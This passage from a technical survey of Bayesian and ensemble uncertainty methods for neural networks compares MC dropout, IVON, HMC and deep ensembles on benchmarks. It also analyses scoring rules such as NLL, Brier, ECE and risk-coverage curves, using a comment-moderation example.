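A full covariance matrix would remove the independence assumption, but a single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and would need about 500 billion covariances. Most practical variants reduce the amount of randomness instead.

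Monte Carlo dropout needs no new parameters. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) take q to be the distribution over weights that dropout creates, in which each column of a learned weight matrix is kept with probability p and otherwise set to zero. Estimating the expected log-likelihood with one random draw per example gives the ordinary dropout training loss. The divergence from a Gaussian prior is approximately a penalty on the squared weights, which most training code already includes. So a network trained in the usual way with dropout has already been fitted by approximate variational inference.

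Researchers dispute whether this is really Bayesian. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, point out that the divergence in the derivation is undefined, because dropout puts all its probability on a finite set of weight settings, to which a Gaussian prior gives zero probability. Adding a little noise to q and shrinking it toward zero makes the divergence grow to infinity, but subtracting a constant that does not depend on the learned weights leaves a usable objective with the same gradients as dropout training. The repaired objective is no longer a lower bound on the evidence, which may explain why users have to tune dropout's settings on held-out data.

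Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, call MC dropout essentially non-Bayesian. They applied it to a model with ten weights, where dropout can produce only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different models. None was the true model, so the approximate posterior gave it zero probability. Dropout also produces many separate peaks even when the real posterior has one, because the peaks come from switching weights off, not from the data. The zero-probability objection would also count against a deep ensemble, which contains even fewer networks, so it is a poor guide to prediction quality.

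The disagreement between dropout's predictions may not measure a lack of data. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the dataset grows, for example when a moderation site labels ten times as many comments. But Foong and colleagues cite an earlier result that dropout's uncertainty does not fall with more data in linear models with a fixed dropout rate and penalty.

### Last-layer and Rank-1 methods

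Last-layer variational inference learns a distribution only for the final layer's weights and gives every other weight a fixed value. In a two-class text classifier whose last layer receives 768 numbers, that layer has 1,538 weights, including the offsets, so even a full covariance matrix needs only about 1.2 million distinct entries. Prediction takes little extra compute because the rest of the network runs once and only the last layer has to be sampled. Gillis and Trappenberg list a version that avoids sampling. Because the last layer receives only the output of the earlier layers, the method can miss unfamiliar inputs. If the earlier layers turn a Finnish comment into numbers typical of English ones, the estimated uncertainty will be no higher than for a typical English comment.

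Rank-1 variational inference covers the whole network but uses far fewer random quantities. Each layer keeps an ordinary weight matrix W and learns distributions for two vectors, r and s. The effective weight in row i and column j is W_ij · r_i · s_j. A 1,000 × 1,000 layer has a million weights but needs only 2,000 random numbers. Weights in the same row share r_i, so they vary together, which mean-field does not allow. The distribution of r and s can also be a mixture of several Gaussians, so one training run can produce several somewhat different networks.

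### IVON

Another line of work keeps the mean-field family and improves the optimiser. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, introduced the Improved Variational Online Newton method (IVON), which closely resembles Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks. IVON does not learn σ by separate gradient steps. It calculates σ from a running estimate h of the loss's curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes as a weight moves. Each step works as follows:

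1. Draw w from q and compute the gradient ĝ of the average loss on a small batch.
2. Estimate the curvature as ĥ = ĝ(w − μ)/σ².
3. Update the running gradient: g ← β₁g + (1 − β₁)ĝ.
4. Update the running curvature: h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ).
5. Move the mean: μ ← μ − α(ḡ + δμ)/(h + δ), where ḡ is g corrected for having started at zero.
6. Set the spread: σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)).

Here α is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ control how slowly the running averages change, δ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and λ is normally the number of training examples. The estimate in step 2 works because, on a curved loss, the gradient grows in proportion to the distance from the mean. Single estimates can be negative, but the last term in step 4 keeps h + δ positive. With 50,000 examples, a weight with h + δ = 1 gets a spread of 0.0045, while one with h + δ = 0.01 gets 0.045.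 IVON still treats weights as independent, so in the two-weight example it would also give 19% of the true variance.

The Laplace approximation also uses curvature, but only after ordinary training. It fits a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the curvature at those weights. Laplace and SWAG both approximate the posterior with little compute, but they are not variational methods because neither maximises the ELBO.

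Shen and colleagues report that training with IVON takes almost the same computing resources as training with AdamW, a common version of Adam. When they trained a GPT-2 language model with 773 million weights from scratch, it reached a perplexity (the exponential of the NLL per token) of 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW. On ImageNet, IVON gave 77.5% accuracy and an ECE of 2.2%, compared with 75.2% and 6.6% for AdamW. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) came closer to IVON on ImageNet, with 76.6% accuracy and an ECE of 3.8%.

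The calibration gains can depend heavily on sampling. On CIFAR-100, IVON had an ECE of 2.1% when averaging 64 draws but 15.2% when using only its mean network, which was worse than the 11.3% of a network trained with SGD.

On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network, Shen and colleagues compared more methods:

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network (SGD) | 91.9% | 0.288 | 4.0% |
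| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 5.3% |
| Laplace (last layer) | 91.5% | 0.284 | 3.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.8% |
| SWAG | 92.5% | 0.230 | 2.4% |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.8% |
| Deep ensemble of five | 93.6% | 0.198 | 1.4% |
| Five IVON runs combined | 94.4% | 0.179 | 2.9% |

Bayes by Backprop and IVON both fit independent Gaussians, yet their results differ widely, so much of the poor reputation of mean-field methods may come from the difficulty of optimising them. The five-network ensemble had a clearly lower NLL than IVON but took five times as much compute to train. Combining five IVON runs lowered the NLL further but raised the ECE, as one would expect if averaging makes well-calibrated networks underconfident.

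### Cold posteriors

Bayes' rule fixes how much weight the data get relative to the prior. In practice, deep networks often predict better when the data get more weight than the rule allows. Researchers describe this with a temperature T, which is unrelated to the one in temperature scaling, and replace the posterior with

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

Setting T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. A value below 1 gives a cold posterior, which concentrates more tightly around the best-fitting weights, and as T approaches zero only those weights remain. A variational method can get a similar effect by multiplying the divergence from the prior by T. With T = 0.1, this amounts to counting every training comment ten times. In IVON it means setting λ to ten times the number of examples, which shrinks every σ to about a third if the curvature stays the same.

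This is awkward for the Bayesian argument, because the correct posterior should give the best predictions on average if the model and prior are right. One explanation is a poor approximation. But Foong and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Wenzel and colleagues used sampling instead of variational inference, judged the sampling accurate enough, and attributed the problem to the prior. Shen and colleagues mention a mismatch between the model and the data as another reason to change λ.

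A user who tunes T on held-out data chooses the amount of weight uncertainty by trial, much as dropout users choose the dropout rate. Shen and colleagues kept λ at the number of examples except when fine-tuning on small datasets, which is how text classifiers are usually trained.

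## Why several separate solutions can beat one well-described solution

In the CIFAR-10 comparison above, a deep ensemble of five networks had a lower NLL than any method that used a single training run, even though an ensemble does not represent the uncertainty around each member. The leading explanation is that separate training runs reach different modes and compute different functions, while a variational approximation mostly samples variations on one function.

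### Different modes, different predictions

Two networks can have different weights and still make the same predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, can change a network's weights a lot without changing any output. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared both the predictions and the weights of image networks trained from several random starts. On CIFAR-10, the weight vectors of any two trained networks were nearly orthogonal, and their predicted labels differed much more than those of one network at two stages of training.

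They then sampled networks from the neighbourhood of one trained network in four ways: moving in random directions, applying dropout, adding independent Gaussian noise to each weight, and adding Gaussian noise with a few correlated directions. They plotted each sample's accuracy against how often it disagreed with the original network. Independently trained networks had a better trade-off between accuracy and disagreement than any of the four kinds of sample, and their advantage was larger on harder datasets and with stronger networks. Their errors still overlapped, since they disagreed less often than networks with unrelated errors would. On CIFAR-10, two networks with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would disagree on about 19% of images.

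Fort and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. They measured how far five predictions spread around their average, which is proportional to the disagreement term of an ensemble. The spread was 0.384 for five independent runs, about eleven times the 0.034 for independent Gaussian noise around one solution. Networks from a single run had a spread of 0.153.

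The Gaussians used the means and spreads of the weights over the last part of ordinary training, much as SWAG does, and none of these neighbourhoods came from maximising the ELBO. The experiment shows that networks close to one solution make similar predictions, but a variational method that learned wider spreads might find more variety.

The differences between runs came more from the random starting weights than from the order of the examples. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes a related finding from 2020. After an early phase of training, runs that continue from the same weights with different example orders end in the same basin, meaning the loss stays low along the straight line between their final weights. This strengthens the earlier doubt about ensembles of fine-tuned text classifiers.

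### What the predictive average needs

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, apply the mode explanation to the Bayesian integral, which averages predictions over the posterior. They argue that this average can be accurate without an accurate picture of the whole posterior. A second network that makes the same predictions as the first adds almost nothing to the average, however plausible its weights are.

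In the earlier example of a comment with a new word, half the plausible networks gave a 0.9 probability of abuse and half gave 0.1, so the correct predictive average was 0.5. Suppose the first half forms one mode and the second half another. A variational approximation fitted to the first mode gives 0.9 however many samples the user draws. If each training run is equally likely to reach either mode, an ensemble of five contains both with probability 15/16, and the average prediction approaches 0.5 as the ensemble grows.

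An ensemble can also get the average wrong, because training does not necessarily reach modes in proportion to their posterior probability. If the first mode held 90% of the probability and training reached both modes equally often, the correct average would be 0.82, but a large ensemble would give 0.5.

Wilson and Izmailov tested the argument on a small regression problem, where they could combine 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to get a nearly exact answer. An ensemble's predictions quickly approached that answer as they added networks, up to 50. The mean-field approximation stayed about equally far from it however many samples they drew, and it was overconfident between clusters of data.

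D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, got a less favourable result on a similar problem, where their ordinary ensemble also missed the uncertainty between two clusters. Independent training evidently does not always produce the variety that the argument depends on, and we cannot tell from problems this small how often it does in large networks.

### A comparison with near-exact sampling

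Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on networks of realistic size. HMC treats the current weights as a particle on a surface whose height is minus the log posterior. It gives the particle a random push and follows its path in small steps, each of which needs the gradient over the entire training set. It then accepts or rejects the end point using a rule that corrects for the error introduced by the finite steps. If the chain runs long enough, the accepted points are samples from the posterior.

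On CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 steps. Three chains of 290 samples each, including the first 50 that were discarded, needed about 61 million passes through the training data. Izmailov and colleagues spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips. They proposed HMC only as a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

They measured how often each method chose the same label as HMC. They also measured total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two methods' class probabilities, averaged over test images. The first row of the table compares one HMC chain with the other two combined. SGLD is a sampling method that needs less computation than HMC and adds noise to gradients from small batches.

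| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Same label as HMC, clean | Total variation from HMC, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single network (SGD) | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

On clean images, the results support Wilson and Izmailov. The ensemble was closer to HMC than the mean-field approximation was, and HMC was the most accurate method. HMC also had better accuracy and NLL than the ensemble on film-review sentiment, with a text network trained from scratch. Calibration was similar across methods, except that single networks had the highest ECE on images.

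The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary training. Izmailov and colleagues left out data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the training images, because it has no clear place in the likelihood. Practitioners normally use it, and Fort and colleagues reached 90% with a single network of similar size trained with it.

When Izmailov and colleagues turned off augmentation in the code from the study by Wenzel and colleagues, the advantage of cold posteriors disappeared. On film reviews, which involved no augmentation, the ordinary posterior at T = 1 gave the best accuracy and NLL. These results suggest that the cold posterior effect comes mostly from augmentation and does not show that standard priors are bad.

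The ensemble outperformed HMC on corrupted images, reversing their ranking on clean ones. Noise, blur and similar damage lowered HMC's accuracy by almost 19 points and the ensemble's by less than 12. On the most heavily corrupted images, even a single ordinary network did better than HMC. Making the posterior colder improved HMC's robustness, although this was unnecessary on clean data.

A plausible cause is how the methods treat weights that the training data don't determine. If a pixel is always black in training, its weight never affects the fit, so the weight's exact posterior is as wide as its prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes the weight towards zero. When noise lights up the pixel at test time, the ordinary network's output barely changes, while the output of each network sampled from the posterior changes by an arbitrary amount.

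HMC was slightly better than the ensemble at OOD detection. It gave a random CIFAR-10 image higher confidence than a random house-number image 88.1% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the ensemble. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100 instead, HMC scored 85.7% and the ensemble 85.3%.

### Did the chains converge?

No finite run of HMC can prove that it has found all the important regions of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues checked whether their chains agreed by computing the ratio of the variance of the pooled chains to the average variance within a chain. A ratio near 1 means the chains cover the same range. For the predicted probabilities, the ratio was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on film reviews. Some weights had very large ratios, so the chains were sampling different regions of weight space.

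Later critics argued that the chains' predictions disagree too much to represent the true posterior. The table partly supports this. One chain chose a different label from the other two on 6% of clean images, which is a lot given that the combined prediction is wrong on only about 10%. On corrupted images the chains differed on 14%, so distance from HMC is a less reliable measure there of how well other methods approximate the posterior.

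If the checks are right, they also complicate the mode explanation. A single chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated modes, yet its predictions varied nearly as much as those from several chains. For the same total computation, two or three chains were only slightly better than one. Large connected regions of good weights must therefore contain networks that make quite different predictions. Fort and colleagues also found that predictions changed along curved low-loss paths between two trained networks, while accuracy stayed almost constant. A method may therefore not need separate modes if it covers enough of such a region, but a Gaussian around one solution usually covers too little.

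### Closeness to the posterior is not the whole reason

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, used the published HMC samples to judge newer methods on CIFAR-10. SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout and iVON (an earlier version of the IVON optimiser) were all closer to HMC in total variation than a deep ensemble was. Combinations of several iVON or SWAG runs were the closest.

In Izmailov and colleagues' table, the older mean-field approximation was farther from HMC than the ensemble was. Since iVON is also a mean-field method, this again suggests that the older method's main problem was optimisation and tuning.

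Seligmann and colleagues found that ensembles were usually more accurate than these three methods on image tasks with realistic distribution shift. If ensembles did well mainly because they were close to the posterior, the three methods should generally have predicted better. Two other results also count against this explanation. HMC itself failed on corrupted images, and among the sampling methods that need less computation, some of those closest to HMC lost more accuracy under corruption.

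The ensemble may succeed for a simpler reason, based on Jensen's inequality, which holds whether or not the networks represent a posterior. Averaging works best when every member predicts well and the members make different errors, and independent training tends to produce such members.

### Adding local uncertainty to each member

If separate modes and the spread around each mode both matter, combining them should work better than either alone. Wilson and Izmailov proposed MultiSWAG, which fits a SWAG Gaussian around every member of an ensemble and averages 20 samples from each. On blurred CIFAR-10 images, MultiSWAG had a lower NLL than an ordinary ensemble with the same number of training runs, and the advantage was largest under heavy blur.

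Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether the benefit lasts as ensembles grow. They trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and design, and fitted a local approximation around each one. They then drew 30 random combinations of these networks for each ensemble size (2, 5, 10 and 20). They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, film-review sentences from SST-2 and the energies of molecules from QM9. Their text classifier was a small version of BERT, a transformer, trained without pre-training to save computation.

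The table shows the NLL with one member and with twenty. The CIFAR-10 results are for the smaller of two network designs.

| Method | CIFAR-10: 1 → 20 | CIFAR-100: 1 → 20 | SST-2: 1 → 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 0.222 → 0.139 | 1.022 → 0.755 | 0.412 → 0.388 |
| With SWAG | 0.180 → 0.143 | 0.960 → 0.772 | 0.401 → 0.397 |
| With last-layer Laplace | 0.208 → 0.146 | 0.997 → 0.779 | 0.412 → 0.388 |
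| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.181 → 0.147 | 0.942 → 0.797 | 0.404 → 0.381 |

Every approximation in the table lowered the NLL of a single image network, but with twenty members, ordinary ensembles had the lowest NLL on both image datasets. On CIFAR-10, SWAG still had a slightly lower NLL than ordinary ensembles with five members (0.149 against 0.151), but a slightly higher one with ten.

On SST-2, Laplace tied with the ordinary ensemble at twenty members, SWAG was worse, and dropout was better. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that dropout did better because its rate was better tuned to prevent overfitting, not because it averages over random passes. Dropout also changes the training itself, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. IVON did badly on this text task. A single run was only 65.5% accurate, and the NLL was still 0.543 with twenty members, though Jordahn and colleagues did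 not tune IVON extensively.

Ensembling itself also helped less on text. Going from one ordinary network to twenty cut the NLL by 37% on CIFAR-10 but by only 6% on SST-2. The SST-2 result comes from one small classifier, trained from scratch and about 82% accurate, so the pattern may not hold for text in general.

On the molecular data, SWAG ensembles still outperformed ordinary ones at twenty members. But ensembles that used only the centre of each SWAG Gaussian did even better. The improvement therefore came from moving each member to a better point, while sampling around that point made the predictions worse.

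Jordahn and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for these results. Predictions stopped improving by 200 samples. Giving members unequal weights did not help, since the best weights on held-out image data were almost exactly equal. This also reduces the concern that an ensemble gives its modes the wrong weights, at least for predictions on familiar images.

Shrinking the Gaussians around the ensemble members lowered the NLL in almost every case tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For medium-sized SWAG ensembles on CIFAR-10, an intermediate spread beat both the original spread and no spread at all. Each local approximation had been tuned to make a single network predict well, but Wu and Gales showed that averaging calibrated members tends to make an ensemble underconfident. The ECE on CIFAR-100 fits this explanation. Laplace lowered it from 6.6% to 2.5% for a single network but raised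 it from 4.9% to 8.2% for an ensemble of twenty. Tuning the members jointly might therefore recover some of the benefit of local uncertainty.

In OOD detection, however, ensembles with local approximations remained slightly better at telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, even with ten or twenty members. For SST-2, the unfamiliar inputs were sentences from financial news. No single approximation was best on every dataset, and the improvement usually came with a worse NLL on familiar data.

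Local approximations also take extra resources. SWAG with 100 stored directions needs roughly 100 times as much memory per member as an ordinary network, so the same memory could hold a far larger ensemble of ordinary networks.

### Whether deep ensembles are Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Wilson and Izmailov reply that an ensemble approximates the Bayesian predictive average by replacing the posterior with a few equally weighted points. They add that ensembles also respond to data as a Bayesian average does. Some older methods combine models because the truth may be a mixture of them, and they keep combining them however much data arrive. A Bayesian average instead assumes that one setting of the weights is right and gradually settles on it. Members of a deep ensemble share one design and one training set, so their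 predictions should also converge as the data determine the answer.

D'Angelo and Fortuin object that adding members to an ordinary ensemble is not guaranteed to bring it closer to the posterior. Training moves each member to a peak of the log posterior. If the posterior over one weight is a bell curve, every member ends at its centre, so even an ensemble of a million networks shows no uncertainty.

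Their remedy is to make the members repel each other. At each step, member i moves by

w_i ← w_i + ε [∇ln p(w_i | D) − Σ_j ∇k(w_i, w_j) / Σ_j k(w_i, w_j)]

where ε is the step size, both gradients are with respect to w_i, and k(w_i, w_j) = exp(−‖w_i − w_j‖²/h) measures how close two members are, on a scale set by h. The first term pulls the member towards a peak. The second estimates how the density of members changes around it and pushes it away from crowded areas. The two balance when the members are spread out in the same way as the posterior. D'Angelo and Fortuin show that the method converges to the true posterior as the number of members goes to infinity and the density estimate becomes exact.

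A few members give no such guarantee, and members with different weights may still make similar predictions. They therefore also tested a version that repels the members' outputs. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, this lowered the NLL from 0.129 to about 0.125 and improved OOD detection. On CIFAR-10, it raised the NLL from 0.277 to between 0.282 and 0.288, and the chance of correctly ranking a familiar and an unfamiliar image by entropy fell from 84% to about 79%. Repelling the weights left both figures almost unchanged. The stronger Bayesian justification did not reliably lead to better predictions. Similarly, Abe and colleagues found that rewarding disagreement often harmed large networks.

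Jain and Bates justify ensembles without assuming that the members are samples from a posterior. They prove that, with enough data, the disagreement under the exact posterior approximately equals the disagreement among networks trained on randomly reweighted versions of the dataset. For two classes, this disagreement is about v/[2p(1 − p)], where p is the true probability of one class and v is the variance of the predicted probability. Since v is inversely proportional to the number of examples, doubling the data should halve the disagreement.

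In their experiments, an ordinary ensemble ranked test inputs in nearly the same order as a ranking by the part of this disagreement that comes from training randomness. The rank correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.96, with the highest for the fine-tuned news classifier.

The proof is less useful for deep networks than the experiments are. It assumes that one identifiable setting of the weights generated the data, which Jain and Bates admit is doubtful for neural networks. With a unique best-fitting setting and a perfect optimiser, the members of an ordinary ensemble would all agree. The theorem therefore cannot explain why training randomness is a good substitute for posterior uncertainty. The experiments also compared ensembles with reweighted training rather than samples from a posterior.

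## Scoring probabilities and scoring abstention

In Shen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, a single IVON run had a lower ECE but a higher NLL than a deep ensemble of five networks, so the better method depends on the score. The most important measure for the moderation site is how many mistakes would remain if the classifier answered only the inputs it was most confident about and passed the rest to a person. Neither score measures this directly.

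### Scores for the probabilities

For n test inputs, write p_i for the probability that the classifier gives to the true label of input i. The NLL and, for two classes, the Brier score are

NLL = −(1/n) Σ ln p_i

Brier = (1/n) Σ (1 − p_i)²

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score differ most on confident mistakes. If a two-class model gives the true label a probability of 0.01, that input adds 4.61 to the NLL's sum and 0.98 to the Brier score's. At 0.0001, it adds 9.21 and nearly 1.00. A few very confident errors can therefore dominate the NLL of a whole test set, while no input can add more than 1 to the Brier sum. Some researchers sum the squared differences over all classes, which doubles the two-class Brier figures.

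Unlike these two scores, the ECE is not a proper scoring rule. To compute it, one sorts the inputs by confidence into bins B₁, …, B_m, often ten of equal width, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_j/n) · |accuracy(B_j) − confidence(B_j)|

where n_j is the number of inputs in bin j. Suppose a bin contains a single comment whose true probability of being abusive is 0.8. Predicting 0.8 leaves a gap of 0.2 if the comment is abusive and 0.8 if it is not, so the expected gap is 0.32. Predicting 1 gives an expected gap of only 0.2. This reward for exaggeration fades as the bins fill up, but a second problem remains. If half of all comments have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.7, predicting 0.8 for every comment gives an ECE of about zero on a large test set, exactly as the true probabilities do. The expected NLL does register the lost information, rising from 0.468 to 0.500.

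### Scores for the ranking

Abstention depends mainly on ranking the inputs well. The user ranks them by confidence, or by another measure such as entropy, and accepts predictions only for the most certain fraction. That fraction is the coverage, and the error rate on it is the selective risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, and the area under it (AURC) summarises the curve in one number, where lower is better. Some papers plot accuracy instead of error, so their area is one minus the AURC and higher is better.

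The AURC depends heavily on the few most confident answers, because at low coverage the selective risk divides the number of errors by a small number of answers. Suppose a classifier makes one error on ten inputs, and the AURC is the average selective risk over the ten possible coverages. Moving the error from first to second place in the confidence ranking lowers the AURC by 0.1, while moving it from ninth to tenth lowers it by only 0.011. A revised score, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of inputs, including those the classifier declined. Either move lowers the AUGRC by 0.01.

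A third score, the AUROC for error detection, is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. It equals 0.5 for a useless ranking and 1 for a perfect one. For a large test set with error rate r, the two scores are related by

AUGRC = r · [(1 − r)(1 − AUROC) + r/2]

A classifier can lower its AUGRC by making fewer mistakes or by ranking them lower in confidence. The AUROC measures only the ranking, so a less accurate classifier can have the higher AUROC if its extra mistakes have low confidence.

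### Chow's rule

The risk-coverage curve leaves open how much to answer. Chow's rule settles this when the user can put a price on human review. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and a review λ. If the confidence p is the true probability of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the user should answer when

p > 1 − λ

and abstain when p is lower. A site that considers a wrong decision ten times as costly as a review has λ = 0.1 and should automate only decisions with confidence above 0.9. Confidence never falls below 1/K with K classes, so abstaining makes no sense if a review costs more than 1 − 1/K.

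The rule compares confidence with a fixed threshold, so it requires calibrated probabilities as well as a good ranking.

### Two models with the same accuracy

In this example, two classifiers each label eight of the same ten comments correctly. Model A has a confidence of 0.8 on every comment. Model B has a confidence of 0.999 on five comments, all of which it labels correctly, and 0.99 on the other five, of which it labels three correctly. The last column of the table gives model B's scores after temperature scaling. The three areas assume that each comment stands for many like it and that the user breaks ties at random.

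| Score | Model A | Model B | Model B, T = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.196 | 0.145 |
| ECE (ten bins) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| AUROC, right against wrong | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AURC | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| AUGRC | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Expected error at half coverage | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Before scaling, model A does better on every measure of probability quality, and model B does better on every measure of ranking quality. At half coverage, a user of model A has to pick five of the ten comments at random and should expect one error, while a user of model B picks the five with confidence 0.999 and gets no errors.

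Now suppose an error costs 1 and a review costs 0.15, so that Chow's rule requires a confidence above 0.85 to answer. Model A sends all ten comments to a person, for a total cost of 1.5. Model B answers all ten and makes two errors, for a cost of 2, so it costs the site more than Model A despite its better ranking. With the scaled probabilities, Model B answers the five easy comments and sends the other five to a person, which lowers its cost to 0.75.

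A temperature of 3.5 minimises model B's NLL on these ten comments. It lowers the two confidences from 0.999 and 0.99 to 0.876 and 0.786. The mean confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.83, which removes most of the overconfidence on average. The ECE is still 0.15 after scaling because no single temperature can move one group's confidence to 1.0 and the other's to 0.6. Model A gains nothing from any temperature. Its ten comments all have the same confidence, and scaling would keep them tied. Raw NLL thus mixes a fault that is easy to repair with one that is not, so it is fairer to compare methods at their best temperatures.

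With two classes, temperature scaling preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence. If the top logit exceeds the other by d, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), which increases with d at every temperature T. With three or more classes, the ranking can change because the confidence depends on all the other logits. For example, at T = 1 an input with logits 4, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.965, and an input with logits 3, 0 and −10 has a confidence of 0.953. At T = 2 the confidences are 0.787 and 0.817, so the order reverses. Raising the temperature shifts probability to both of the other classes in the first input, but almost entirely to one class in the second.

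### The costs built into a score

*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen et al., 2026) examines which decisions the usual scores are suited to. It calls a score decision-aligned with a family of decisions if those decisions can be weighted so that the score ranks any two sets of predictions the same way their weighted loss does, including ties.

For the moderation site, let removing an acceptable comment cost c and leaving up an abusive one cost 1 − c, so that the two costs add up to 1. The cheapest policy is to remove a comment when its probability of abuse, f, exceeds c. Other sites have other values of c, and a weighting π(c) expresses how much each value matters. If a comment is in fact abusive, sites with c above f leave it up, and the total cost is

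∫_f^1 (1 − c) π(c) dc

The integral equals the Brier score, (1 − f)², when π(c) = 2, and the NLL, −ln f, when π(c) = 1/[c(1 − c)]. Accuracy corresponds to putting all the weight on c = 0.5. These formulas come from earlier statistical work, which Schneider and colleagues extend to other scores and decisions.

They call all three weightings pathological. Accuracy gives both kinds of error the same weight. The Brier score treats every cost ratio as equally important, although missing a disease, for example, is often far worse than treating a healthy patient. The NLL's weight is 4 at c = 0.5 and 101 at c = 0.01, and it grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1. At those extremes, one kind of error carries almost no penalty, so a site could remove everything or nothing without using a classifier.

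Calling the NLL's weighting pathological seems too harsh. If model B gives an abusive comment a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 4.61, and half of it comes from values of c between 0.01 and 0.1. At those values, leaving up abuse is 9 to 99 times as bad as a wrongful removal, and some sites may well agree. The weighting that Schneider and colleagues prefer for such decisions peaks at c = 0.1. Their definition also counts a weighting as pathological merely for being uninformative, so it rules out the Brier score for every application.

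The same weightings apply to Chow's rule with two classes. The user abstains, with a loss of λ, when λ is smaller than 1 − p. For larger λ the user answers, with a loss of 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. The average loss over λ, weighted equally from 0 to 0.5, is (1 − p)² for a right answer and p² for a wrong one, which is again the Brier score. The Brier score therefore measures abstention for a user who sets the threshold from the losses and trusts the stated confidence. The risk-coverage curve measures it for a user who fixes the coverage and needs only the ranking. Model B has a poor Brier score but a good risk-coverage curve.

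Schneider and colleagues prove that the ECE cannot be aligned with comment-by-comment decisions under any weighting. The site's cost is an average over comments, so the effect of changing one prediction doesn't depend on the others. An aligned score must share this property, but the ECE doesn't. Suppose two comments, one of them abusive, fall in a bin that runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and the first comment's predicted probability rises from 0.45 to 0.55. If the second comment's is 0.45, this change removes a gap of 0.05 between the bin's average prediction and its fraction of abusive comments, but if the second's is 0.55, the change creates a gap of the same size.

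The area under the retention curve, another name for the AURC, fails in the same way. In one of their examples, an abusive comment's predicted probability of being abusive falls from 0.9 to 0.51, so its label is still right but less certain. If a second, acceptable comment has a probability of 0.8, its label is wrong, and the area rises from 0.25 to 0.75 because the user would now answer the mislabeled comment first. If the second comment has a probability of 0.01, its label is right and the area stays at zero.

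This proof applies to decisions that the site makes separately for each comment. If moderators have time to review exactly half of the comments, the decisions depend on each other, because each comment sent to them displaces another. Schneider and colleagues did not include this case. The AURC suits users who fix the coverage in this way, since it is by construction the average error rate over all coverages. Its weakness is that it weights all coverages equally, while few sites care as much about the error rate at 5% coverage as at 95%.

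### Testing the scores on decisions

To see how much alignment matters in practice, Schneider and colleagues trained ten kinds of classifier, including a deep ensemble of five networks, on five small tabular datasets. They used Kendall's τ to compare each score's ranking of the classifiers with the ranking by decision cost. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. For decisions with unequal error costs, the median τ ranged across the datasets from 0.50 to 0.69 for the NLL, 0.45 to 0.72 for the Brier score, 0.34 to 0.74 for the retention area and 0.16 to 0.61 for the ECE.

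Their own score for these decisions, described below, reached a τ of 0.58 to 0.80. It had an advantage because they drew the costs from the same weighting that the score uses. The NLL came fairly close despite its supposedly pathological weighting, and the ECE was usually the weakest of the four standard scores. The standard scores did worse when the task was to pick out the few cases most likely to be positive, where the NLL's τ ranged from −0.24 to 0.55.

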